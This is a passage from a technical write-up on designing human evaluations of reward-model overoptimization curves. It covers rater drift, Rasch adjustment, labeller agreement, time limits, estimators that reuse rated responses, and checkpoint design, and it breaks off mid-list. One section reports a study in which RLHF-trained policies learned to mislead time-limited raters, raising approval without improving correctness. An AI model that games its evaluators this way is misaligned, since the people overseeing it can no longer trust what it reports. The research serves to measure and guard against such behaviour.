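Pairwise judgments remove the effect of drift in leniency, because a rater who becomes harsher is harsher on both responses in a pair. If the second reviewer in the interview study was equally strict about everything, that reviewer would have distorted a curve of pairwise judgments much less than a curve of average scores.

Zhang and Esposito found that two reviewers' scores differed by 1.40 standard deviations for latency (how long the agent paused) but by only 0.13 for the structure of the conversation. The stricter reviewer reported critical failures in 2.0% of recordings, compared with 5.0% for the other. The two might well disagree about whether a slow, well-organized agent is better than a quick, muddled one.

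A change in how raters weight criteria does not cancel out in a pairwise comparison, because the two responses differ on those criteria. Suppose response A is 2 points better than B on detail and 1 point worse on accuracy. A rater who weights the two criteria equally puts A ahead by 0.5 points and, by the logistic preference formula, chooses A 62% of the time. If the weights shift to 60% for detail and 40% for accuracy, A's lead grows to 0.8 points and its win rate rises to 69%. If they shift to 30% for detail and 70% for accuracy, A's win rate falls to 48%.

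The further a policy moves, the more its responses may differ from the baseline's in length, confidence or formatting. A change in how much weight raters give those features then has a larger effect on their comparisons, so drift in raters' criteria tends to produce a bias that grows with d.

### Detecting and removing drift

The first defence is to have every rater judge all the checkpoints in random order. Fatigue and staff changes then affect each checkpoint about equally, so they are not confounded with distance. Randomizing which response appears first also helps, because a tired rater who always picks the one on the left then adds only noise.

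Randomization spreads a change in raters' criteria evenly over the study but doesn't remove it. Suppose the bias per unit of d grows steadily from zero to 0.06 over the study. A randomized study would have an average bias of 0.03 and place the peak at 5.76 nats. The peak would be at about 4.8 nats using only the first half of the judgments and about 6.8 using only the second. Analysing the halves separately can therefore expose the problem if there are enough judgments.

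Hidden repeats, in which a rater unknowingly judges the same item twice, test for drift more directly. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis from research papers, including whether they found them annoying. Of 80 hidden repeats, the first annotator gave the same label to 61 and the second to 67. Between the first and second batches, the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% to 10.0%, but only two of the repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed from it. Eighty repeats are too few to detect such a shift, since a rise of 4.4 percentage points would add only three or four "annoying" labels.

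The paper argues that when items are in random order, drift affects comparisons between groups less than it affects absolute rates, because it shifts all groups alike. This holds if the annotator becomes more or less easily annoyed in general, but not if they become more sensitive to a phrase that is especially common in one group.

An anchor item, a fixed comparison repeated throughout the study, serves a similar purpose for a whole pool of raters. Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between their supervised baseline and the reference summaries in most batches, and found that labellers' preference stayed relatively constant, within noise. They don't say how large the noise was. If each batch had 200 anchor judgments, the difference in preference rates between two batches would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, and a real shift of 10 points would go undetected about half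 the time.

The anchors might have missed a change in how labellers judged the habits that a heavily optimized policy acquires, because neither the supervised baseline nor the reference summaries had those habits. An anchor that compares checkpoints from opposite ends of the curve would be more sensitive to such a change. In the example where the bias grows from zero to 0.06 per unit of d, the preference between 60,000 draws and 4 draws would shift by about 7 points from the first half of the study to the second. Detecting that shift with 90% power takes about 1,050 anchor judgments in each half, and these judgments also help to estimate the curve.

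#### Rasch models

Statistical models can adjust for differences between raters after the fact. The many-facet Rasch model, developed for educational testing, describes how likely a rater is to give a score of k and not the next lower score:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the response, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the difficulty of the step up to score k. Fitting the model to many ratings gives an estimate of quality that adjusts for rater severity. Raters must be linked by shared responses, either directly or through other raters. If one group rates only early checkpoints and another only late ones, no model can separate differences in severity from differences in response quality.

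Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to data from Stiennon and colleagues, in which 15 people rated news-article summaries from 19 sources on a seven-point scale. By raw averages, T5, a model trained without human feedback, ranked highest among the language models. After the adjustment, two policies trained with human feedback ranked above it and above the human-written references. The change is large enough to matter, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a version that included source as a factor. Separate fits do not necessarily share a zero point, so the new ranking needs confirmation.

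Standard Rasch models hold each rater's severity constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes extended versions that capture shifts in severity. Researchers can also estimate a separate severity for each rater in each week, if raters overlap within weeks. This would help a study that uses absolute scores. In a pairwise study severity has already cancelled, so the model needs a term for criteria, such as length:

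log-odds that a rater prefers A = (θ_A − θ_B) + λ(L_A − L_B)

L is the response's length, and λ is how much a given rater favors longer responses, which can change each week. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch methods to ratings of hateful comments, recommends treating poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the quality being measured. If a model without the length term stops fitting in the fifth week, raters may have changed what they look for.

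These adjustments remove differences between raters and between weeks, but they cannot remove a bias that all raters share throughout. Adding the same amount to every λ and subtracting the matching multiple of length from every θ leaves the predictions unchanged, so researchers can't tell from the data how much of the average preference for length is a mistake. Zhang and Esposito's study has the same limit, because a drift common to both reviewers would look exactly like a change in the agent. To settle the question, researchers need an outside standard, such as expert judgment or an answer they can check.

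### What labeller agreement can and cannot show

Researchers usually show that labellers are good enough by measuring how well they agree with experts. Stiennon and colleagues treated their own judgment as the standard and hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. In an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, the labellers liked summaries that copied from the source text, and they rated the model's summaries highly when the researchers thought them fairly poor.

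To avoid a repeat, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room, measured agreement throughout and dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (plus or minus 2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (plus or minus 4). Replacing a researcher with a labeller therefore added little disagreement. The difference between the two rates is within the noise, so it doesn't show that labellers were better judges than researchers.

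The 77% figure is of limited use for an overoptimization curve because it describes agreement only at about d = 0. Every summary in that set came from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, the kind of model from which reinforcement learning started. Labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time in the evaluations of the final policies against the references. Stiennon and colleagues report no separate figure for the heavily optimized policies on their curve, where agreement matters most.

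Agreement also depends on how hard the comparison is. The hardest pairs were two samples from the same optimized policy. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on these pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest pairs. Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, and about 95% of the time after discussing the comparison. Some of their initial disagreement probably came from details that one of them had missed, although people may also give way during a discussion.

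An agreement rate does not measure the direction of the errors. Suppose labellers and experts disagree on 23% of pairs. If labellers favour the optimized policy in half of those pairs, both groups report the same win rate. If labellers favour it in 13% of all pairs and experts favour it in the other 10%, the labellers' win rate is 3 points higher, but the agreement rate is still 77%. A study of the curve should therefore report the direction of disagreement at each checkpoint.

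Taking a majority vote among labellers reduces random error, but it is expensive. When Stiennon and colleagues used the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If the labellers' errors are random, this makes the observed margins about 1.23 times as large, so a three-person vote provides as much information as about 1.5 single judgments but costs as much as three. Voting also doesn't remove shared biases, since three people who all like confident answers will still choose the confident answer.

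### Crowd workers and experts

Outside summarization, crowd workers and experts have sometimes reached different conclusions about the same systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in the output of leading translation systems. The translators' ranking differed substantially from crowd workers' ranking, and the translators clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) found that untrained evaluators did no better than chance at distinguishing GPT-3's text from human text. Brief training raised accuracy to at most 55%.

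Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that people notice fewer factual errors when a response is written assertively. If optimization makes a policy more assertive, as it may when the proxy was trained on judgments from people with the same bias, this bias will grow as optimization increases.

None of these studies compares lay and expert raters at a series of KL distances. They make a bias in the running example's direction plausible, but we can't use them to estimate how quickly that bias changes with KL distance.

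### What happens when raters have little time?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured raters' errors before and after optimization on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's answer and argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and the researchers did not tell raters which policy had produced the response.

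| Task and reward | Raters' error rate before | After | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple automatic tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points in the three settings, while correctness barely improved. If a curve had used approval as its gold standard, nearly all of its rise would have been bias. Raters put in as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes for both policies in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the optimized policy's programs (558 seconds against 540). The errors were also systematic, because an error rate of 58.5% on a two-option question is worse than guessing.

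The reading task gave raters too little time to read the passages in full. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and at 240 words a minute a person can read about a fifth of one in three minutes. The correct answers came from annotators who had no time limit. *QuALITY* (2021), the dataset behind the task, told them to expect to spend 45 to 55 minutes on an article and its questions, and discarded an annotator's responses from any round in which their accuracy was below 75%.

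Wen and colleagues used one time limit per task, so their experiment shows how hurried raters responded to optimization but not how much a longer limit would have helped. They also don't relate the errors to KL divergence. The three increases in approval would roughly match a bias of 0.03 per unit of d if the policies were at about 4, 10 and 23 nats. Approval of a single answer differs from a pairwise margin, but the running example's bias does not seem unreasonably large compared with these results.

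ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* raises a serious objection to the experiment. It reports that the training code cut the reading passages so short that the policy could not have worked out the answer in 86–88% of cases, and that the reward model did not see the passage at all. Under those conditions, a policy can still learn to sound convincing even if it cannot learn to answer correctly. With full passages, a newer language model and some other changes, accuracy in the general-reward setting rose from 49% to 72% during training. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation. The ICLR Blogposts analysis ran experiments in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

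The criticism is mainly about what made the policy misleading, not whether raters were misled. The human error rates are still valid measurements of those policies, but they are probably higher than they would be in a well-built training process. The error rates also suggest that the bias depends on the proxy, so researchers cannot measure it once and subtract it from every curve.

#### Is more time always better?

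On simpler tasks, extra time may add little. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), crowd workers answered yes-or-no questions about short videos. Workers who took longer found slightly more of what was in the videos (a correlation of 0.227, or about 5% of the variation between workers), but their positive answers were hardly any more reliable (0.036). These correlations compare different people, and slower workers may differ in other ways.

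Maddalena (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, ran four experiments on judging whether documents were relevant and found that time limits improved the results. Both this work and *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, by Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, describe the benefits as unexpected. A time limit may keep raters focused when the answer is visible at a glance, but it is unlikely to help them find a subtle error late in a long argument, which judging a heavily optimized response may require.

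A fast rater is not necessarily careless. The seven annotators in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept one of the fastest, a professional reader with a steady pace, after checking that the overall win rate did not depend much on that person. This check is weak with seven annotators, because removing someone whose win rate differs from the others' by 20 points changes the average by less than 3 points.

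Payment also affects how fast raters work. Stiennon and colleagues paid labellers by the hour rather than per comparison, which removes one reason to rush, but they also required a minimum speed.

### Many quick judgments or fewer careful ones?

Whether quick judgments are better than careful ones depends on whether haste causes noise or bias. Suppose a quick judgment takes 2 minutes and a careful one takes 10. If haste only makes raters guess 30% of the time, the measured margin shrinks to 70% of its true size, and a study needs about twice as many judgments to detect it. Quick judgments are still the better choice in this case, because each takes a fifth of the time and the study therefore needs less than half the total rating time.

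Now suppose that quick judgments have the running example's bias of 0.03 per unit of d and careful ones have none. At the true peak, quick judgments then make the win rate 6 points too high. The next table shows the typical error in the win rate there, calculated as the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error.

| Rater time for the checkpoint | Quick judgments | Typical error | Careful judgments | Typical error |
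|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 150 | 7.3 points | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 20 hours | 600 | 6.3 points | 120 | 4.6 points |
| 100 hours | 3,000 | 6.1 points | 600 | 2.0 points |
| 500 hours | 15,000 | 6.0 points | 3,000 | 0.9 points |

Careful judgments become better at about 9 hours of rater time. Beyond that point, extra quick judgments mostly make the wrong answer more precise.

When 147 and 60,000 draws are compared directly, part of the bias cancels and 3.5 points remain. Careful judgments then become more accurate than quick ones after about 27 hours of rater time. At that point, both methods have a typical error of 3.9 points, too large to establish a fall of 5.1 points. So if the assumed bias is realistic, a study with enough rater time to detect the decline reliably would also be more accurate with careful judgments.

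The same reasoning applies to hiring experts, but the consideration is the price of each judgment instead of the time it takes. Experts are worth the extra money if lay raters' bias grows with optimization, but rarely if lay raters are only less consistent.

### Whose judgment is the target?

Calling the difference between hurried and careful ratings a bias assumes that the careful rating is the right one. A developer could object that most chatbot users are not experts and do not spend ten minutes on an answer. If the product is meant to please these users, their quick reactions are the right measure of quality, and the curve that peaks at 5.76 nats is the true one.

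This is a reasonable position when reading the response is the whole benefit, as with a joke or a short story. It is much weaker when the response has consequences later. Someone who approves a program after ten minutes wanted a program that works, and will find out if it doesn't. For such tasks, a first impression is only a prediction of quality, even if it is the intended user's.

There is also a scientific reason to use ordinary labellers. The closest human equivalent of a gold model is a pool of people who provide both the training comparisons and the final ratings, under the same instructions and time limits. Having experts give the final ratings would add a difference between labellers and experts that the synthetic experiments left out. If the experts' curve then peaked earlier than the formula predicted, researchers could not tell whether the problem lay in the formula or in the labellers'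 comparisons.

| Who rates | What the curve measures |
|---|---|
| The pool that labelled the proxy's training data, under the same conditions | How far the proxy departs from the judgments it learned to predict |
| Users at their normal pace | How much people like the responses when they first read them |
| Experts without a time limit | Quality by a considered standard, including errors that other readers miss |
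| An answer key or a set of tests | Correctness, and nothing else |

Researchers testing the synthetic formulas should start with the original labellers. Those deciding how far to optimize a medical or programming assistant need experts or a check of the answers. If researchers can afford two groups, having both judge the same pairs directly measures the gap between their standards. In the running example, the groups' preferences between answers picked from 147 draws and answers picked from 60,000 differ by 3.5 percentage points. If the groups disagree on a quarter of the pairs, detecting that difference with 90% power takes about 2,200 pairs, each judged once by each group.

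## How can a fixed number of judgments cover more of the curve?

In the calculations so far, each judgment has counted toward one checkpoint or one comparison. Researchers can cover more of the curve with the same number of judgments if they count one rating toward several values of n or choose more carefully which checkpoints to rate.

### Reusing rated responses

Best-of-4 and best-of-16 both select from the starting policy's responses, so a single response can win at both checkpoints. An appendix by Nakano and colleagues uses this overlap. For each prompt, the policy writes N responses, with N at least as large as n, and the proxy ranks them from worst to best. The estimate for best-of-n is then a weighted average of their scores, in which the i-th response from the bottom has weight

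C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n responses from N. Response i is the best of a set of n if the other n − 1 members all rank below it, which happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) sets. The estimate is unbiased because each set is a fair sample of n draws.

With N = 16 and n = 4 there are 1,820 possible sets.

| Rank by proxy score | Sets won | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 455 | 25.0% |
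| 2 | 364 | 20.0% |
| 3 | 286 | 15.7% |
| 4 | 220 | 12.1% |
| 5 | 165 | 9.1% |
| 6 to 13 | 330 | 18.1% |
| 14 to 16 | 0 | 0% |

The top response wins every set that contains it, so its weight is always n/N, here 4/16.

The weighted average has an effective sample size (one divided by the sum of the squared weights) of 6.3, so it is about as precise as 6.3 independent ratings of best-of-4 responses. Splitting the 16 responses into four separate groups would give only four winners to average.

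Nakano and colleagues designed the estimator to save model samples, not human effort. They averaged scores from a second reward model trained on separate comparisons, and used human evaluations sparingly because these were "noisy and expensive". Gao and colleagues used the same estimator with their gold model to fill in the curve at intermediate values of n. A model can score all N responses at little cost, but human raters have to be paid for each rating.

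The estimator still works with human raters, who can compare each of the 16 responses with a fresh response from the starting policy. The weighted average of their verdicts estimates the win rate. The table gives the calculated effective sample size at each checkpoint, assuming that all verdicts are equally noisy.

| n | Effective judgments from 16 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 2.9 |
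| 16 | 1 |

Rating the pool makes sense only when researchers want to estimate quality at several small values of n at once. If they need only best-of-4, rating 16 separate best-of-4 winners is much better.

The estimates for different n also have correlated errors, with a correlation of 0.90 between n = 4 and n = 8. If raters happen to overrate the top response, both estimates rise. A curve estimated from one set of pools can therefore look much smoother than you would expect from its error bars, and the smoothness is not evidence that the shape is right. Shared errors cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so measuring the difference between n = 4 and n = 8 takes about a third as many judgments as rating each checkpoint separately against the starting policy. Comparing the two checkpoints directly would take slightly fewer judgments still.

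#### Why rating whole pools fails at large n

For a large pool, Choi and colleagues give the effective sample size for best-of-n as a share of the pool:

(2n − 1)/n²

A judgment of a randomly sampled response provides 75% as much information as a judgment of a best-of-n response when n = 2, 44% when n = 4 and 23% when n = 8. At n = 147, the peak of the running example, the figure is only 1.4%, so raters would have to judge 74 random responses to match one judgment of a best-of-147 response. At n = 1,000 they would have to judge 500, because heavy optimization almost never selects most of the responses they would be judging.

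Researchers can keep part of the benefit by rating only a few responses, chosen according to rank. Suppose each prompt has 1,024 draws and the checkpoints are 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. For each prompt, the study picks one response at random, with a probability equal to its average weight across the five checkpoints. The judgment then counts toward every checkpoint, multiplied by the response's weight there and divided by the probability of picking it. About 27% of the judgments go to top-ranked responses. Each checkpoint gets a calculated 1.3 to 2.6 times as many effective judgments as it would if each judgment counted only once. The gain is smallest at 1,024 draws, where only the top response has any weight. This method takes more computing because every prompt needs all 1,024 draws.

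Researchers can also reuse a rated pool for several proxies. Raters' verdicts on the starting policy's responses don't depend on which reward model later ranks those responses, so re-ranking the pool with each proxy gives an estimate of its curve for small n without new judgments. This doesn't work for large n, because the extreme responses differ from proxy to proxy and most of them will be unrated.

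### Predicting the start of the curve

Choi and colleagues use rated pools to predict human gains before anyone optimizes a policy, a method they call PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion). The reweighting from section 5 gives each item in a fixed pool a weight proportional to e^(t·r), where r is the item's proxy score and t sets the strength of optimization. The KL divergence between the weighted pool and the original measures the amount of optimization.

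This leads to the approximation for the gain given there, A·d + B·d². Let J be an item's human rating minus the average rating, and let Z be its proxy score rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then

A = √2 × average(J·Z)

B = average(J·Z²) − ⅔ × average(J·Z) × average(Z³)

A is large when people give high ratings to the items that the proxy scores highly. The first part of B is negative when items with extreme proxy scores, high or low, are worse than average. The second part corrects for skewed proxy scores. If a few items score far above the rest, the same t produces more KL divergence, so a given distance allows less optimization.

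The approximation is exact at every distance if the proxy scores follow a normal distribution and quality is cZ + eZ². The gain is then √2·c·d + 2e·d². If c is positive and e is negative, the gain rises and then falls, so the two coefficients would predict the peak. In practice, a pool of ordinary responses contains too little information about what happens near the peak. With normal scores, the effective share of the pool is exp(−2KL), which is 82% at 0.10 nats but 0.03% at 4 nats, where a pool of 1,600 responses would have an effective size of about half a response.

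#### How well the predictions worked

Choi and colleagues tested the method on existing ratings. In SummEval, five crowd workers and three experts rated 1,600 summaries on four qualities. For each quality, the researchers used each rater's scores in turn as the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores as the gold standard, which gave 32 curves. They built 141 curves in the same way from expert error ratings of translations (WMT MQM) and 10 from ratings of short stories (OpenMEVA). For four more curves, they used GPT-4o's scores of the SummEval summaries as the proxy.

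For each curve, they estimated A and B from a random 30% of the items, predicted the gain on the other 70%, and repeated the split 50 times. The table gives the average absolute error at 0.10 nats, in each dataset's rating units.

| | SummEval | GPT-4o as proxy | Translations | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 0.215 | 0.068 | 0.852 | 0.333 |
| Error using A and B | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
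| Error using A alone | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| Error using rating reliability alone | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.623 | 0.021 |

The error with both coefficients is 4% to 17% of the gain. The reliability baseline, which assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to true quality, does much worse on three of the four datasets. Knowing how consistent the ratings are is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well the proxy tracks the ratings.

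Averaged over five distances up to 0.10 nats, adding B reduced the error by 34% on SummEval, 22% with GPT-4o, 26% on translations and 6% on stories, where the improvement could be chance. Two simpler methods gave nearly the same errors. One fits two coefficients by least squares to the 30% sample's own reweighted curve. The other is isotonic regression, which assumes that quality never falls as the proxy score rises. Since isotonic regression cannot represent a decline in quality but did about as well as PACE, the data probably contain little decline.

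The test was also fairly easy because items in the two parts of a split could share a source text or come from the same system. The reweighting covered the whole pool, so some of the gain may have come from favouring texts that are easy to summarize or translate, whereas best-of-n chooses among responses to one prompt. Coefficients from one dataset predicted gains on another only roughly. When Choi and colleagues moved from summaries to translations, using some of the translation ratings cut the error from 0.044 to 0.026.

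#### Why this does not test a peak

The checked range ends at 0.10 nats, which is too low to include even best-of-2 (section 5). Only four of the 2,101 best-of-n results that Choi and colleagues calculated fell inside the range. Those four did so because 85% to 89% of the items shared the top proxy score.

B is also the harder coefficient to estimate. Depending on the dataset, 25% to 53% of its single-split confidence intervals included zero. On SummEval, a second expert rating per item reduced the average error in B from 0.062 to 0.043, which is why the method uses repeated ratings. For 300 items, the second rating requires 300 more judgments. Extreme proxy scores can also make estimates of B unreliable. When the researchers raised 1% of the story scores by eight standard deviations, the new estimates were almost uncorrelated with the original ones (−0.11).

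They trained one policy, a 3-billion-parameter language model, but a reward model supplied the gold scores. They reweighted 32 existing responses per prompt by how much more likely training had made each one, rather than collecting new responses from the trained policy. At an average of 0.04 nats, the gain was about half what the ideal reweighting would have given. The prediction from A and B had an average error of 0.017, only 17% less than the error from predicting no gain.

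PACE could still help a study of the full curve by measuring its initial slope. Choi and colleagues show that best-of-n is the same kind of reweighting, with the logarithm of a response's rank in place of its score. If the best-of-n formula holds near the origin, putting the log rank into the equation for A gives the coefficient a. With 2,500 verdicts on ordinary responses, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.014, compared with 0.027 from spreading the same number over the usual five checkpoints. An accurate value of a would greatly reduce the number of verdicts needed to estimate b (see section 5).

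This extension is untested. Choi and colleagues leave single ratings and pairwise preferences to future work, and nobody seems to have checked the best-of-n formula against human ratings so close to the origin. Overestimating the slope by 0.01 would move the fitted peak in the running example inward by about 0.1 in d.

### Where to place new judgments

A design specifies which checkpoints raters will judge and what share of the judgments each will receive. The best design depends on the goal. *Optimal experimental designs for inverse quadratic regression models* (2008), which covers another family of curves that rise to a maximum and then fall, notes that designs can be compared by many criteria. The two relevant here are how precisely a design estimates a and b together and how precisely it locates the peak.

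If the best-of-n formula is correct, either goal needs only two checkpoints besides the starting policy. For estimating both coefficients, half the judgments should go to the farthest checkpoint and the other half to a checkpoint at half that distance. For locating the peak, the nearer checkpoint should be at about 0.41 times the farthest distance. The slope of the curve at the peak is a weighted sum of the two measured margins, and each checkpoint should receive judgments in proportion to the absolute value of its weight.

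The table compares designs for the running example. Each design estimates the peak's location with a standard error of 0.17 in d, the same as the usual five checkpoints give with 10,000 judgments. Raters compare each checkpoint with the starting policy.

| Checkpoints (n) | Share of judgments at each | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 | Equal | 10,000 |
| 11 and 1,024 | Equal | 5,900 |
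| 6 and 1,024 | 56% and 44% | 5,700 |
| 6, 147, 1,024 and 60,000 | Equal | 1,800 |
| 14 and 60,000 | 43% and 57% | 960 |

The two designs with 1,024 draws and one nearer checkpoint need almost the same number of judgments, so the choice between the two goals matters little. Extending the range matters far more, because a checkpoint well past the peak shows clearly how much the curve bends, while several checkpoints near the peak mostly measure the same height again.

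Distant checkpoints reduce the number of judgments needed but not always the total cost, so they are most useful when judgments are expensive. With a new prompt for each judgment, the design with 14 and 60,000 draws needs about 33 million responses, which would take roughly 1,850 A100 chip-hours at the speed Coste and colleagues reported. At the prices assumed in section 3 ($0.33 per crowd judgment and $2 per chip-hour), this design would cost about $4,000, compared with $3,600 for the design that shares judgments evenly among five checkpoints. With expert judgments at $5 each, it would cost about $8,500, compared with $50,000 for the five-checkpoint design.

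#### The best design depends on the answer

These designs assume that the peak is at d = 2, but the study is trying to find the peak. Bartroff (2011), in *A New Characterization of Elfving's Method for High Dimensional Computation*, addresses the same problem for yes-or-no responses whose log-odds follow a quadratic curve, a model medical researchers use for treatments that work best at a moderate dose. The dose with the highest response rate is a ratio of two coefficients, like a/(2b), and calculating the best design requires initial estimates of those coefficients.

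Evenly spaced checkpoints are never the best design, but they can be safer than a design optimized for the wrong curve. Suppose the peak in the running example were really at d = 1. The curve would then return to the starting policy's quality at d = 2, and the most precise design would put every judgment there, at 147 draws. If raters split evenly between that checkpoint and the starting policy, the peak must be at half that checkpoint's distance. The five evenly spaced checkpoints would need 25% more judgments than this design, and the design with 6 and 1,024 draws, tuned for a peak at d = 2, would need 42% more.

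Using the wrong formula for the curve does more harm than starting from the wrong coefficients. *A reinforced learning approach to optimal design under model uncertainty* (2023) reports that, in dose-response studies, Dette and colleagues found designs for estimating the minimum effective dose to be moderately robust to wrong coefficients but highly sensitive to the wrong type of curve.

The two-checkpoint designs have this weakness in an extreme form, because a formula with two coefficients passes exactly through any two points. For the plateau in section 4, where the margin is 0.15(1 − e^(−2d)) and quality never falls, fitting the best-of-n formula to the exact win rates at 6 and 1,024 draws gives a peak at about 82 draws, and the fit shows no error that would reveal the problem. The design with 6, 147, 1,024 and 60,000 draws is better. It takes nearly twice as many judgments as the two-checkpoint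 design with 60,000 draws, but it can reveal a poor fit, and it includes a checkpoint where a real decline would be obvious.

#### Sharing prompts and draws

Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the noise in a comparison (section 3). In the design with 6 and 1,024 draws, sharing prompts reduces the number of judgments needed by about 19% if prompts account for a fifth of the variance and affect both checkpoints equally. The reduction is smaller if the effect of a prompt grows with optimization.

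Sharing also saves computation, since the first 147 of a prompt's 60,000 draws can serve as its best-of-147 pool. When pools are nested this way, the best of 1,000 draws is also the best of the first 147 in 14.7% of cases. These ties don't need to be judged, and the remaining pairs have a larger margin. Section 3 estimated that detecting the difference between 147 and 1,000 draws takes 54,000 direct judgments, and skipping the ties lowers this to about 39,000. Between 147 and 60,000 draws, the winners almost never coincide, so skipping ties saves almost nothing.

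### Looking for two evenly matched checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints directly saves judgments, as section 3 showed, and it can also locate the peak. Under the best-of-n formula the curve is symmetrical, so if raters are evenly split between two checkpoints on opposite sides of the peak, the peak is halfway between them. If they are not evenly split, the margin shows how far the peak is from the midpoint:

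distance from midpoint = margin / [2b(d₂ − d₁)]

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the two checkpoints. A positive margin means raters prefer the farther checkpoint, so the peak is beyond the midpoint.

In the running example, policies with 4 and 60,000 draws are almost exactly matched, and their midpoint, d = 1.98, is very close to the true peak. If b is known, about 270 direct judgments are enough to locate the peak with a standard error of 0.17, compared with 960 for the best design in the table. Uncertainty in b matters little when the margin is near zero, because the correction is then small.

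The method depends less on the formula than fitting a curve does. If the curve has a single peak, that peak lies between any two evenly matched checkpoints, whatever the curve's shape. Symmetry is needed only to estimate the peak as the midpoint between them. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the curve falls more slowly than it rises, so the midpoint overshoots the peak, by about 8% when the nearer checkpoint is at 0.4 times the peak distance.

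Choosing which pair of checkpoints to compare is difficult because researchers don't know in advance which nearby checkpoint will match a distant one. They have to use early results to decide what to compare next.

### Deciding as the results come in

Mohankumar and Khapra (2022), in *Active Evaluation*, tested 13 "dueling bandit" algorithms for finding the best of several text-generation systems. These algorithms use the results so far to choose which pair of systems to compare next. They replayed existing human judgments from 13 datasets and counted how many each algorithm needed to identify the best system in at least 190 of 200 runs. The most efficient algorithm, RMED, needed 80% fewer judgments on average than comparing every pair equally often.

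On one dataset of 11 systems, from Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarization, equal allocation needed 5,893 judgments and RMED needed 1,162. The choice of algorithm matters, since Knockout needed 4,953 on the same data. RMED reduced the number of judgments by between 40%, on one set of translations, and 97%, on a set of 28 paraphrasing systems.

Equal allocation is a weak baseline for finding the best system, because eleven systems form 55 pairs and only ten of them include the best one. Much of the saving in judgments comes from quickly dropping systems that are clearly worse. A study of an overoptimization curve cannot drop bad checkpoints, because the ones far past the peak are the evidence for the decline.

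Searching for the best checkpoint would also waste judgments where the curve is flat. In the running example, the two best of the five usual checkpoints are 64 and 256 draws, and their win rates differ by 0.11 points. Telling them apart with 90% power would take about two million direct judgments. An algorithm that has to name the better one would use nearly all its judgments on a difference that has no practical importance and reveals little about the shape of the curve.

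A two-stage study suits the problem better. The pilot spreads its judgments over a wide range of checkpoints, and the researchers use the fitted curve to choose a pair that should be evenly matched. (Lee's theorem on proportional allocation does not rule this out, because it concerns types of prompt, not checkpoints.)

Suppose the pilot collects 1,000 judgments, split equally among 6, 147, 1,024 and 60,000 draws. In the running example, this would estimate the peak's location with a standard error of 0.23 in d. If that estimate is one standard error too high, the researchers would compare 60,000 draws with 14 instead of the better match, 4. Even then, about 120 direct judgments of that pair would reduce the standard error to 0.17, while continuing with the pilot design would take about 820 additional judgments to reach the same level. Most of this saving comes from comparing the pair directly,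 and the pilot mainly helps the researchers choose the pair.

If an adaptive algorithm stops sampling a checkpoint after a few unlucky verdicts, the checkpoint's measured win rate stays too low because no later judgments correct it. Fixing the size of both stages in advance and using new prompts for the second avoids most of this bias. Rater drift is harder to avoid because random ordering spreads it evenly within each stage but not between stages. The second stage should therefore repeat some of the pilot's comparisons to measure the drift.

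Waiting for results doesn't have to slow the raters much. Mohankumar and Khapra found that the algorithms still worked when several annotators judged pairs in parallel and the results arrived late. A two-stage study needs only one pause, to fit the pilot curve and generate responses for the chosen pair.

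## Can model judges stretch a human budget?

A language model can compare two responses for a fraction of a cent, so researchers often use one as a judge in place of human raters. Treating its judgments as the gold standard would make the study another synthetic experiment, with the drawbacks described in section 1. A safer approach keeps human judgments as the standard and uses the model only to make the human estimate less noisy. This would save roughly an eighth to a quarter of the human judgments on ordinary preference data, but probably less past the peak in human-rated quality.

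### Correcting a judge with a random sample

Suppose researchers want the human win rate of an optimized policy over the starting policy. With hypothetical figures, the method works like this:

1. The judge compares 20,000 pairs of responses and picks the optimized policy's response in 58% of them.
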